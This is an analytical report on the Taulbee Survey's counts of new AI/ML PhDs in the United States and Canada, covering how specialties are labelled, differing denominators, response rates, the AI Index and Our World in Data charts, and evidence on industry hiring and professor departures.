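# New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, and AI's share of computing doctorates

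## What the Taulbee Survey counts as an AI doctorate

About a tenth of new computing PhDs in the United States and Canada specialized in artificial intelligence (AI) in 2010, and more than a quarter did by 2023. Both figures come from the Taulbee Survey, a questionnaire that universities receive every autumn from the Computing Research Association (CRA), a group of North American computing departments and research laboratories.

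The Computing Research Association's *The CRA Taulbee Survey* counts as an AI doctorate any PhD in computer science, computer engineering or information that the recipient's department files under "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" (AI/ML). The recipient need not have been enrolled in an AI degree programme, which few computing departments offer at doctoral level. The figures therefore depend on which departments respond and which heading each department picks for each graduate. AI's share also depends on the denominator. The "more than a quarter" reported for 2022–23 is a share of the doctorates "for which the area was known", and departments report the area of many graduates as unknown.

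### The survey and its mailing list

The survey is named after Orrin E. Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh, who ran it for the Computer Science Board until 1984. It has been sent out every autumn since 1974, and the annual data go back to 1970.

CRA calls each respondent a "unit" because most are departments but some are whole schools or colleges. According to *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025), CRA sent that year's survey to its own members, members of its Deans group and participants in the iSchools Caucus, an association of information schools, provided that they were in North America and granted PhDs in a programme with a strong computing component. Other eligible programmes could ask to join in later years. Participation is voluntary, unlike in the US government's own collection of degree counts.

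Information schools are the newest addition to the survey, and the Computing Research Association (CRA) first included them in autumn 2008. CRA's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends from the 2008-2009 CRA Taulbee Survey* (2010) defines "information" as information science, information systems, information technology, informatics and related subjects with a strong computing component. In *Upward Trend in Undergraduate CS Enrollment; Doctoral Production Continues at Peak Levels* (2009), Stuart Zweben, who wrote the survey's reports for many years, counted 77 information doctorates in that first year, out of 1,877 in all, and noted that earlier surveys would have missed nearly all of them. The addition came before 2010, so it does not affect the series that people usually quote.

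The Taulbee Survey goes out each autumn, is named for that year, and covers doctorates from the academic year that just ended. The 2024 survey covers those awarded from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024, and the 2025 survey covers the next twelve months. Some doctorates in the 2024 survey were therefore awarded in 2023, which slightly affects comparisons with calendar-year counts.

### How a graduate gets a label

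The Computing Research Association's *CRA Taulbee Survey User Manual* (2025) sets out the procedure for the 2025 round. The department chair fills in a pre-registration form and names a "data liaison", who receives a link to the questionnaire and can forward each section to one member of staff. Whoever completes the section on doctorates uploads a spreadsheet with one row per graduate and eight columns: an internal reference, the field of the degree (computer science, computer engineering or information), gender, race or ethnicity, type of employment, location of employment, primary specialty and secondary specialty. The spreadsheet became compulsory in 2025, according to the questionnaire, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Main Survey (2025)* (2025). Graduates supply information only if the department decides to ask them. CRA asks staff to make every effort to find the information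 and to use "Unknown" only as a last resort.

The specialty columns accept only entries from a fixed list, which had twenty options in 2025. Besides AI/ML itself, three options are close to it: robotics and vision, human-computer interaction, and informatics for biomedicine or another science. Six cover building and running computer systems: software engineering, operating systems, networks, security, high performance computing, and programming languages with compilers. The other ten are theory and algorithms, numerical and scientific computing, graphics with visualization, databases with information retrieval, social computing, information systems, information science, computing education, "Other", and "Unknown".

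Hardware/architecture, which had 44 graduates in the 2024 results, does not appear in the manual's list, and CRA gives no reason there.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) does not define the specialty headings either. The *CRA Taulbee Survey Definition Guide* (2025) explains how a teaching professor differs from an associate professor but has no entry for AI or any other specialty. Staff who are unsure which heading fits can write to CRA.

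Departments have a lot of discretion in choosing a thesis's primary heading. For example, a thesis on training a neural network to find tumours in medical scans could reasonably go under machine learning, computer vision or biomedical informatics, but only the first adds to the AI count.

The 2024 results suggest how much the AI count depends on where departments draw the borders between specialties. Departments put 545 graduates under AI/ML, 107 under robotics/vision, 119 under human-computer interaction and 56 under biomedical and other scientific informatics. Adding the robotics and vision graduates would raise the AI count by a fifth, to 652. Adding all three groups would raise it by half, to 827, which is surely too high, since plenty of research on human-computer interaction has nothing to do with machine learning. Departments can also overcount AI by filing under AI/ML a graduate who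 applied a standard learning method to a problem in another area. As these methods spread through the rest of computing, more theses fall on the border, and part of the growth in AI could come from departments changing how they classify these theses. The published totals provide no way to separate that from a real change in what students work on.

Data on graduates' secondary specialties would help if they went back far enough. *Doctoral Programs*, the doctoral chapter of the Computing Research Association's (CRA) 2025 results, charts secondary specialties separately from primary ones. It is unclear when CRA began collecting them. The 2024 table by specialty lists each of the 2,352 graduates under only one heading.

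Although "Unknown" is meant as a last resort, units use it often. In 2024 it had 545 graduates, the same number as AI/ML. Type of employment was also unknown for 406 of the "Unknown" graduates, so units probably knew little about them or did not enter what they knew, rather than struggling to choose between two specialties. AI's share that year was 23 percent with all 545 "Unknown" graduates included in the total and 30 percent without them.

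### Changes to the category

The Taulbee Survey once grouped robotics with AI. Zweben (2005), in *Record Ph.D. Production on the Horizon; Undergraduate Enrollments Continue in Decline*, reported "AI/robotics" as one area in the 2003–04 survey and graphics and human-computer interaction as another. CRA revised the list of areas for the 2007–08 survey, partly to suit the information schools. Zweben's report on that survey still used "AI/robotics", which overtook operating systems and networks that year as the largest area, but he may have been combining new headings to compare them with the old ones.

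The survey had certainly separated artificial intelligence from robotics soon afterwards. The Computing Research Association's *Undergraduate CS Degree Production Rises Doctoral Production Steady* (2011) lists artificial intelligence, without robotics, among the areas that grew in 2009–10. The association's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2012) lists "Artificial Intelligence" and "Robotics/Vision" separately in figures that pool four years of data. Since that article appeared in September 2012, its data must go back to about 2007–08, so the split probably came with that year's revision.

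The Computing Research Association (CRA) later added "Machine Learning" to the category's name. The 2012 article uses only "Artificial Intelligence", while CRA's *Expanding the Pipeline*, an article on doctorates from the 2012 to 2018 surveys, uses "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" throughout. The exact year of the change is unclear. It is also unclear whether departments saw the new name on the form in all seven years or CRA applied it afterwards to older answers.

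Robotics is not much of a problem for the series since 2010, because it had left the category by then. The category's longer name is a bigger problem. Departments might once have listed graduates in data mining or statistical learning under databases, theory or "Other", then switched to AI/ML when the form listed machine learning by name. Some of the growth could be relabelling. But a new name should have most of its effect within a year or two, so it would not explain growth that continued long after.

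### Who answers

The response rate is the number of units that answered divided by the number that the Computing Research Association (CRA) invited. Siek and Batten give the figures up to 2024, and CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* adds the latest year.

| Survey year | US computer science | US computer engineering | Canada | US information | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 158 of 172 (92%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 21 of 27 (78%) | not yet surveyed | 189 of 229 (83%) |
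| 2010 | 150 of 184 (82%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 29 (62%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 195 of 265 (74%) |
| 2021 | 142 of 195 (73%) | 6 of 35 (17%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 171 of 282 (61%) |
| 2024 | 129 of 210 (61%) | 3 of 38 (8%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 157 of 314 (50%) |
| 2025 | 120 of 176 (68%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 141 of 226 (62%) |

The response rate rose in 2025 because the invitation list shrank from 314 units to 226, so the increase is no sign of better coverage. The number of units that responded fell by 16 to 141, which would have been 45 percent of the old list, a lower rate than in any year since 1995. CRA does not explain the shorter list, but it may be connected to the pre-registration form introduced that year, which determined whether a unit received the survey.

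The 2,198 doctorates in the 2025 results come from 109 of the 141 units. The other 32 either had none to report or gave no numbers.

The survey's coverage of computer engineering has been low for as long as it has reported the field separately. Zweben explained in 2005 that many computer engineering programmes sit inside departments of electrical and computer engineering that keep no separate statistics for the two subjects, and that many of those departments had not heard of the survey or did not know why it mattered. Canadian participation declined more recently, and Canadian units supplied only 116 of the 2,352 doctorates in 2024. A figure for "the United States and Canada" is therefore very nearly a figure for the United States. With so few Canadian respondents, a single large department can noticeably change Canada's numbers. Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton are all long-established centres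 of machine learning research, so Canada's AI count would depend on which universities replied.

A department that doesn't respond lowers the recorded number of AI doctorates, but it changes AI's percentage only if the share of its graduates who work on AI differs from that of the departments that do respond. CRA says that larger and more research-intensive units may report more consistently. If those units also award a larger share of their doctorates in AI, falling response would raise AI's overall share even if no department changed. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Since 2025, CRA has addressed changes in response by basing most of its trends on a matched cohort, meaning units that reported in every year of the comparison.

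### Doctorates outside the survey

Some people who write a thesis on AI would be missing from the count even if every department responded. CRA tells departments to leave out electrical engineering. In programmes with mixed names, such as "Electrical and Computer Engineering" or "Math and Computer Science", a doctoral student counts only if the dissertation falls clearly within computing. The survey is therefore likely to miss a student who works on speech recognition in an electrical engineering programme. It is also likely to miss one who develops a new machine learning method in a statistics department, or one who earns a neuroscience PhD by studying learning algorithms. All three fields have long produced AI research, and the survey gives no estimate of how many such doctorates there are.

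A newer gap in the survey's coverage could open if universities move AI into separate units. The Computing Research Association first asked about this in 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* shows that few units had an AI doctorate. Of the 136 that answered the question, 119 had none and 5 were only planning one. Four housed such a programme themselves, two took part in one based elsewhere in the university, and six answered "other". Of the 53 units that said whether they include students of AI doctoral programmes in their Taulbee numbers, 44 said no, but with so few programmes this does not necessarily mean that many students are left out.

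Most of the 44 must therefore have had no AI doctoral students to include. They saw the question because CRA's form displayed it to any unit with a bachelor's or master's programme in AI. The form also displayed it to units with a doctorate in data science, apparently by mistake, since one would expect it to check for a doctorate in AI instead. The number of doctorates missed this way is probably small for now, because so few programmes could produce them.

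## AI's rising share in the survey's own reports, 2010 to 2025

AI's share of all new computing doctorates roughly doubled between the 2011 and 2024 surveys, from 10.8 to 23.2 percent. The more familiar comparison, from a tenth in 2010 to more than a quarter in 2023, overstates the rise because the two shares use different denominators.

CRA's older articles used a third denominator, called "named specialties" here, which leaves out graduates filed under "Unknown" or "Other". The table below therefore has three columns of percentages, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

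| Survey year | AI/ML doctorates | All doctorates | "Unknown" or "Other" | Share of all doctorates | Share of known specialties | Share of named specialties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011, pooled | 715 | 7,178 | 1,512 | 10.0% | – | 12.9% |
| 2010 | about 181 | 1,772 | – | 10.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 193 | 1,782 | 344 | 10.8% | – | 13.4% |
| 2012–2018, pooled | 1,476 | 12,968 | 3,328 | 11.4% | – | 14.4% |
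| 2020 | – | – | – | 14.9% | – | – |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 19.1% | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 2,173 | – | – | 28% | – |
| 2024 | 545 | 2,352 | 691 | 23.2% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 2025 | – | 2,198 | – | – | – | – |

The first row comes from the Computing Research Association's 2012 article on specialties. Zweben's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends* gives the 2011 counts and the 2010 total. Bizot pooled the next seven surveys in *Gender and Ethnic Differences in PhD Specialty Areas*, and Siek and Batten give the 2024 counts and the 2023 total. The percentages for 2010, 2020 and 2021 come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the annual data report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

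Both pooled AI counts are slightly low because they come from tables by gender that omit graduates of unknown gender. The larger problem is in the 2012–2018 row, where Bizot's named specialties add up to 10,274 graduates. Adding the 3,328 "Other" and "Unknown" graduates makes 13,602, but the printed total is 12,968, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. If the error is in the total, AI's share of all doctorates was 10.9 percent instead of 11.4.

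### Which denominator the quoted percentages use

Stanford HAI's 10.2 percent for 2010 is almost certainly a share of all doctorates. Applied to Zweben's total of 1,772, it gives about 181 AI doctorates. Subtracting those and the 193 from 2011 from the pooled total of 715 for the 2008 to 2011 surveys leaves an average of about 170 each for 2008 and 2009. The number would then have risen steadily, from about 170 a year in 2008 and 2009 to 181 in 2010 and 193 in 2011.

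If the 10.2 percent were instead a share of graduates with a named specialty, who made up about 79 percent of graduates in those years, AI doctorates would have fallen by a quarter, from an average of 190 in the two previous surveys to about 143 in 2010. But CRA listed AI among the areas that grew that year.

The 14.9 and 19.1 percent figures presumably have the same basis, since they belong to the same series. AI's share rose about four points from 2020 to 2021, then took three more years to rise another four. Some of that one-year jump could come from more complete reporting, because AI's share of all doctorates rises when departments leave fewer specialties blank.

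The 28 percent for 2023 is a share of doctorates with known specialties, so it isn't directly comparable with the shares of all doctorates for 2021 and 2024. Hazenbush (2024), in *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment*, limited the "more than a quarter" to known specialties, but Inside Higher Ed reported 28 percent of awarded doctorates without that qualification. If departments left as many specialties unknown in 2023 as they did in 2024, AI's share of all doctorates in 2023 would be about 21.5 percent, between the 19.1 percent of 2021 and the 23.2 percent of 2024. Plotting the unadjusted 28 percent with those figures would show AI's share falling in 2024, when there is no sign that it did.

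### The 2024 calculation

The 2024 results are the latest with a printed count for every specialty. The equal counts for AI/ML and "Unknown", 545 each, are a coincidence, and the two shares work out as follows:

- Share of all doctorates: 545 ÷ 2,352 = 23.2 percent.
- Share of known specialties: 545 ÷ (2,352 − 545) = 545 ÷ 1,807 = 30.2 percent.

The lower figure would be the true share if none of the "Unknown" graduates had worked on AI. If all of them had, the true share would be 1,090 ÷ 2,352, or 46.3 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely. The 30.2 percent figure assumes that the unknown graduates resemble the rest, in which case about 164 of them belong under AI and the real count is about 709. That seems the most reasonable guess, but it would be too low or too high if the departments that left the column blank were unusually strong or weak in AI.

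Adding robotics and vision would raise the 2024 share to 27.7 percent of all doctorates, or 36.1 percent of those with a known specialty. In 2011, the broader group had 253 graduates, or 14.2 percent of all doctorates, so its share also roughly doubled. Including the two fields therefore raises the level of the series but makes little difference to its growth.

### When AI became the largest specialty

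AI was already the largest specialty by the 2010 survey. Zweben wrote of the 2011 results that software engineering had replaced networking as "the number two area behind AI", which implies that AI was also first in 2010. It may have been first a little earlier, but the figure for the 2008 survey combines AI with robotics, so it is unclear whether AI alone led that year.

AI's lead was small at first, with 193 graduates in 2011 against 147 for software engineering. Over the 2012 to 2018 surveys, AI had about one and a half times as many graduates as software engineering, which was still second. By 2024, it had more than four and a half times as many as the next named specialty, human-computer interaction.

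Some of that gap opened because the old runners-up shrank.

| Specialty | 2011 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI/ML in 2024) | 193 | 545 | +352 |
| Human-computer interaction | 69 | 119 | +50 |
| Security | 82 | 114 | +32 |
| Robotics/vision | 60 | 107 | +47 |
| Theory and algorithms | 119 | 107 | −12 |
| Databases/information retrieval | 106 | 65 | −41 |
| Software engineering | 147 | 62 | −85 |
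| Graphics/visualization | 111 | 57 | −54 |
| Networks | 140 | 51 | −89 |
| All other named specialties | 411 | 434 | +23 |
| "Unknown" or "Other" | 344 | 691 | +347 |
| Total | 1,782 | 2,352 | +570 |

The named specialties other than AI fell from a combined 1,245 graduates to 1,116, even though computing as a whole awarded more doctorates. Missing data cannot fully explain the fall, because dividing the 545 "Unknown" graduates of 2024 proportionally among the specialties would raise the networks count only to about 66, less than half its 2011 level. Relabelling may account for some of the fall in databases, but it is a less natural explanation for the fall in networks.

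The growth in "Unknown" and "Other" also hides some of AI's rise. These categories covered 19 percent of graduates in 2011 and 29 percent in 2024, none of whom were counted under AI, whatever they had studied. Among graduates with a named specialty, AI's share rose from 13.4 to 32.8 percent, a factor of 2.4, while its share of all doctorates rose by a factor of 2.1.

### More doctorates, or a larger share of them?

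Between the 2011 and 2024 surveys, the number of AI doctorates grew from 193 to 545, a factor of 2.82. This is the product of a 1.32-fold increase in all computing doctorates and a 2.14-fold increase in AI's share of them.

In terms of people, the increase of 352 splits as follows:

- If AI's share had stayed at 10.8 percent while the total grew to 2,352, there would have been about 255 AI doctorates in 2024. Growth in computing alone therefore explains 62 of the 352, or 18 percent.
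- If the total had stayed at 1,782 while AI's share rose to 23.2 percent, there would have been about 413. The larger share alone explains 220, or 62 percent.
- The remaining 70, or 20 percent, exist only because both changed: AI took a larger share of the additional doctorates too.

There is no single correct way to assign those 70. If the two growth factors are compared on a logarithmic scale, which divides the 70 between them, AI's larger share accounts for about 73 percent of the growth in AI doctorates and the larger total of computing doctorates accounts for 27 percent.

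This probably understates the growth in the total, which came from 178 departments in 2011 but only 153 in 2024. Doctorates per department rose from 10.0 to 15.4, an increase of 54 percent instead of 32. On that basis, AI's larger share accounts for about 64 percent of the growth in AI doctorates per department. But the per-department figures may overstate the growth if the departments that dropped out were mostly small. On either basis, AI's larger share accounts for most of the growth in AI doctorates.

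Nearly all of the growth is also fairly recent. AI averaged about 174 doctorates a year in the 2008 to 2010 surveys and 211 a year in the 2012 to 2018 surveys. The number may have grown somewhat towards the end of the second period, but the average was still far below 545. Total doctoral production did not change much in those years either. According to the headlines in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Report* archive, it dipped slightly in 2015, rose in 2016, held steady in 2017, declined in 2018 and recovered in 2019.

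Graduation figures lag behind students' interests. Siek and Batten allow five years between admission and graduation in their plot. If so, the 2024 graduates started in about 2019, and the 2020 and 2021 graduates in the mid-2010s. The series so far provides very little information about how many students have chosen AI since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### The 2025 survey and the matched cohort

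In 2025 the reported total fell 6.5 percent, from 2,352 to 2,198, its first drop in several years. Computer science doctorates, which make up most of the total, fell 6.1 percent, from 2,032 to 1,909. But the Computing Research Association (CRA) also followed a matched cohort of 63 units, where computer science doctorates rose 16.1 percent, from 1,164 to a record 1,351. The cohort's figure in 2020 was 897. CRA attributes the record to the large intakes of 2020 to 2022.

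Subtracting the cohort from the totals leaves 868 computer science doctorates in 2024 and 558 in 2025, so the fall came from respondents outside the cohort. Their loss of 310 was larger than the cohort's gain of 187. Many of the departments that reported degrees in 2024 probably did not do so in 2025, since a one-third cut in output in a single year is unlikely. The average among units that reported any doctorates seems to have risen from 16.8 to about 20.

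Changes in which departments responded had distorted earlier comparisons too, though less badly. The total for 2011 was up 0.6 percent on the year before, but departments that responded in both years awarded 5.2 percent more. In 2023 the error went the other way. The total rose 3.2 percent, while Hazenbush put the increase among departments reporting in both years at 0.8 percent. In 2024 the total rose 8.2 percent, and the increase among departments reporting in both years was 10.5 percent.

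To enter the 2025 cohort, a unit had to have reported both degrees awarded and total enrollment, for at least one doctoral field, in every survey from 2020 to 2025. The units that qualified are not a miniature of the whole sample:

| | Matched cohort | All 2025 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 63 | 141 |
| US computer science units | 56 (89%) | 120 (85%) |
| US computer engineering units | 0 | 2 (1%) |
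| US information units | 5 (8%) | 11 (8%) |
| Canadian units | 2 (3%) | 8 (6%) |
| Public institutions | 71% | 74% |
| Largest of four size bands | 24% | 15% |
| Smallest size band | 6% | 16% |
| Computer science doctorates, 2025 | 1,351 | 1,909 |

The cohort has 45 percent of the units and 71 percent of the computer science doctorates. Its record is good evidence about large American departments that answer every year, but weaker evidence about small departments. It includes only two Canadian units, so it can hardly support any conclusion about Canada.

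The Computing Research Association (CRA) did not extend this method to specialties. Its guide to the 2025 report lists charts of degrees by field, gender and ethnicity for 2020 to 2025, but its chart of specialties covers only 2025. That chart replaces the table that gave a count for each specialty. The accompanying text gives no number for AI and states only that "AI/ML-aligned specialties" have the largest share, a phrase that could include robotics and vision. The most recent AI count printed as a number is therefore 545, for 2024.

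Any 2025 share read from the chart would also be hard to compare with the 2024 share, because the cohort's units supplied 57 percent of reported computer science doctorates in 2024 and 71 percent in 2025. If AI's share of doctorates were ten percentage points higher in those units than in the others, the change in weights alone would raise AI's overall share of computer science doctorates by about 1.3 points. A difference of a point or two between 2024 and 2025 would therefore not mean much. However, a ten-point gap between two groups of departments could not produce the twelve points AI has gained since 2011 as a share of all doctorates, even if one group had entirely replaced the other.

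## The AI Index and Our World in Data versions, and the brain drain claim

The Taulbee Survey's numbers are republished by the AI Index and by Our World in Data, a website of free charts on global trends, where many readers find them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 362 to 442.

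However, departments reported 545 AI/ML doctorates in the 2024 survey, so the chart leaves out 103, nearly a fifth. The chart shows first jobs, and covers only graduates whom departments knew to be working in industry, academia or government in the United States or Canada. Stanford HAI used the chart's total as if it were the number of graduates.

### From 545 graduates to 442

Siek and Batten published a table of jobs by specialty for the 2024 survey, with separate versions for jobs inside and outside the United States and Canada. The AI/ML columns match the chart's total exactly.

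| AI/ML graduates, 2024 survey | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, in the US or Canada | 288 | 288 |
| Academia, in the US or Canada | 145 | 433 |
| Government, in the US or Canada | 9 | 442 |
| "Other", self-employed or unemployed, in the US or Canada | 17 | 459 |
| Type of job unknown, in the US or Canada | 4 | 463 |
| Outside the US and Canada | 24 | 487 |
| Location unknown | 58 | 545 |

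For 42 of the 58 graduates in the last row, departments knew neither the place nor the type of job. The omissions change the number of graduates, and possibly its growth, but make little difference to the split between sectors. Among all graduates with a known type of job, wherever they live, 308 of 497, or 62 percent, went into industry.

Checking the 22 percent requires the number of all AI/ML doctorates in the 2022 survey. Nobody can work that out from the 362, because the share of graduates with a known job varies a lot from year to year. The chart's total was about 85 percent of all AI doctorates in 2010 (154 of roughly 181), 69 percent in 2011 (134 of 193) and 81 percent in 2024. Between 2010 and 2011, the chart's total fell by 13 percent while the number of AI doctorates rose by about 7 percent.

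If the fraction in 2022 was between 69 and 85 percent, there were roughly 425 to 521 AI doctorates that year, and the growth to 545 was roughly 5 to 28 percent. The growth was probably at least 12 percent, though. Working back from the 3.2 percent rise that Hazenbush reported for 2023, departments awarded about 2,106 computing doctorates in 2022. AI's share of them was probably no higher than the 23.2 percent it reached in 2024, which would mean at most about 488 AI doctorates. So 22 percent is plausible for the growth in all AI doctorates, but it could easily be off by several points in either direction.

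The number of units that answered also fell, from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, so growth at a fixed set of departments may well have been higher than any of these figures.

### Why industry has both 65 and 62.75 percent

Stanford HAI gives two figures for the share of 2024's new AI PhDs who went into industry. The text has 65 percent and the chart of shares has 62.75 percent. The numerator is 288 in both cases:

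- 288 ÷ 442 = 65.2 percent of graduates in industry, academia or government.
- 288 ÷ 459 = 62.75 percent when the 17 "other", self-employed and unemployed graduates join the denominator.

According to a footnote, the lines in the chart of shares do not add up to 100 percent because those 17 have no line of their own. The 17 are still counted in the denominator.

Either figure is reasonable, but only the 65 percent is comparable with the 2022 peak of 77 percent (280 ÷ 362). Comparing 77 percent with 62.75 percent would overstate the fall by more than two percentage points.

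### Our World in Data's "total"

Our World in Data's *Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (2024) uses data from the 2024 edition of the AI Index. As of January 2025, the chart covered 2010 to 2022. It was last updated in June 2024, and the next update was due in June 2025.

According to its title, the chart shows a total. A note below the title, worded almost the same as Stanford HAI's footnote, says that the chart leaves out graduates who become self-employed or unemployed or have an "other" employment status. The note is accurate, but in the 2024 survey those groups account for only 17 of the 103 missing graduates. The other 86 had gone abroad, or their departments did not know where they were or what kind of job they had. A reader who checks the note would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chart is nearly complete.

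An earlier Our World in Data chart, *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, was better labeled. It used the 2022 AI Index and, according to its note, covered only AI specialists who came from departments that answered the survey and who "gained employment in government, academia, or industry". The note also included a caution that the share of graduates covered changes from year to year. However, the chart still omitted the requirement that the job be in the United States or Canada.

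Our World in Data also has a companion chart, *Share of computer science PhDs specializing in artificial intelligence*. The two series do not match. The companion gives AI's share for 2010 as 10.2 percent, but the 154 graduates with known jobs were only 8.7 percent of that year's computing doctorates. The companion's title is slightly too narrow, since its note includes computer engineering and information. Its stated range of response rates, 61 to 74 percent since 2010, was right through the 2022 survey but is too high for the next two surveys.

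### Where new AI PhDs go first

Despite the misleading totals, the jobs data are useful for testing the popular claim that industry is draining universities of AI experts. "Brain drain," which normally refers to skilled workers emigrating, here means AI researchers leaving universities for companies or never taking a university job.

The table shows selected years from Stanford HAI's chart. The percentages are shares of graduates known to be in one of the three sectors in the United States or Canada.

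| Survey year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share | Academia share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% | 47% |
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 134 | 48% | 47% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% | 31% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% | 34% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% | 26% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% | 27% |
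| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% | 33% |

In 2011 industry and academia took almost the same number of new AI PhDs, 64 and 63. By 2022 industry was taking three and a half times as many as academia. Well over half of the rise in industry's share came in a single year, between 2011 and 2012, when the numbers were small, so this was not a steady drift away from universities. Industry's share in 2024 was about the same as in 2012.

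The number of new AI PhDs hired by universities fell from 72 in 2010 to 42 in 2015 and stayed below the 2010 level in most years up to 2020. It then grew, and in 2022 it was slightly higher than in 2010. Between 2010 and 2022, the yearly total of new AI PhDs rose by 208, and the number going into industry rose by 204. So industry's high share in 2022 mostly reflects companies hiring from a larger supply, while universities hired about as many as before. This could still amount to a drain if universities needed more AI researchers by then, for example because teaching demand had grown with the field.

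The pattern then reversed. From 2022 to 2024 the total rose by 80, of which academia took 66, industry 8 and government 6.

Stanford HAI wrote in its summary of this change that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia, and repeated both points in the web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The number going to industry was roughly flat, but the share fell by 12 points, as Stanford HAI acknowledges in the main text of the same chapter. Academia took about five sixths of the growth. The chapter also mistakenly describes academia's share as nearly doubling since 2022. The number nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, while the share rose from 22 to 33 percent.

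Stanford HAI went on to argue that these figures challenge the brain drain narrative. They do count against one version of it, in which new graduates desert universities in ever larger proportions. They are weaker evidence that universities are keeping people, because many of the academic jobs are temporary. The 145 academic jobs in Siek and Batten's table divide as follows:

- 62 postdoctoral positions in PhD-granting departments
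- 38 tenure-track posts in PhD-granting departments
- 21 other research posts in PhD-granting departments
- 15 teaching posts in PhD-granting departments
- 9 jobs in other computing departments

Postdocs are the largest group, at 43 percent. A postdoc is a fixed-term research job, usually lasting a few years, and many people move from one into industry. The survey records only a graduate's first job, so someone who starts a postdoc in 2024 and joins a company in 2026 is still counted as an academic in this series.

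The 38 tenure-track posts better measure how many graduates universities have secured for the long run, though some postdocs will get such posts later. They went to 8 percent of the AI graduates who stayed in the United States or Canada, compared with 13 percent of graduates in all other specialties combined. AI does lose a larger share of its new PhDs to companies than the rest of computing does, 62 percent compared with 51 percent, but AI graduates were about as likely as the others to take a postdoc. At least 213 of the 288 industry jobs were in research, so most of these people probably kept doing research of some kind.

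### A dip across computing, and its reversal

Industry's share fell across computing, not only in AI. Among all new computing PhDs with known employment, the share going to North American industry fell from 62.5 percent in 2022 to 57.5 percent in 2023, according to Hazenbush, and to 54.3 percent in 2024. Academia's share rose from a record low of 25.8 percent in 2022 to 30.6 percent in 2023 and 38.7 percent in 2024. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry fell somewhat further over the same two years, but the shared decline suggests a general cause. Weaker hiring by technology companies seems a more likely explanation than new enthusiasm for academic careers among AI graduates in particular.

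The 2025 survey supports that reading, because the change did not last. In the matched cohort, the Computing Research Association found that industry's share of new PhDs from US units fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. Across all US units that responded in 2025, industry's share was similar, at 61.7 percent (935 of 1,515 graduates), although the type of job was unknown for another 578.

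The 2025 results give jobs only for all specialties combined, so there is no AI-only figure to compare with the 65 percent. If AI graduates followed the overall change, their industry share would now be around 72 percent, close to its 2023 level, but this is a guess. Still, it would be unwise to describe the shift towards academia as a lasting trend when it has already reversed in the figures for all specialties.

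### Professors who leave

First-job data also leave out people who already work at universities. A department could hire a new AI PhD every year and still lose its best-known professors to Google, and the Taulbee jobs table would record only the hiring. Much of the worry about a brain drain concerns those professors. The AI Index (2021) covered faculty departures in a section based on research by finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin.

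In the later version of that research, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted departures by hand. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using keywords and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. They found 14,532 profiles and kept the 4,086 of people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts. They then looked for anyone at a North American university who had moved to a company, or taken a company job alongside their university post, between 2004 and 2018.

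They found 211 AI professors who left, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI start-ups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. The professors leaving also became more prominent. At universities that lost someone, the leavers' share of citations to AI professors rose from around 5 percent between 2005 and 2011 to almost 19 percent by 2018.

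Not all of these were outright losses, since 70 of the 211 kept a university affiliation. But the search missed people. When Gofman and Jin checked four universities in detail, their LinkedIn sample included an average of 71 percent of the AI professors there. The early counts may be especially low, because someone who left in 2005 and has since retired is less likely to have a profile.

The 40 departures in 2018 are about as many as the 38 new AI PhDs in the 2024 survey who went straight into tenure-track posts. The comparison is loose because the years differ and universities also hire from postdocs, other fields and other countries, but it suggests that departures on this scale make a difference to the number of AI professors.

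Gofman and Jin also examined whether the departures hurt students, matching them to 504 founders of AI start-ups who had graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. Classes produced fewer founders when more tenured AI professors had left four to six years before graduation. An increase of one standard deviation in these departures was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders and 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, nor did departures of untenured professors.

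The proposed explanation is that students who arrive after a professor has left never learn what that professor would have taught them, while students already enrolled learn at least some of it. Two other results support this. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no such decline, which makes a general problem at the affected universities less likely. And 87 percent of the AI founders set up in a different city from their university, so local economic trouble is a poor explanation. The study is still observational, and the effect appears for only some of the time windows and types of professor tested, so the evidence that departures affected students is weaker than the count of departures itself.

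They found no sign that departures made universities less attractive to strong doctoral applicants, as measured by winners of prestigious AI fellowships. This gives no reason to expect that the universities that lost professors contributed fewer AI doctorates to the Taulbee series.

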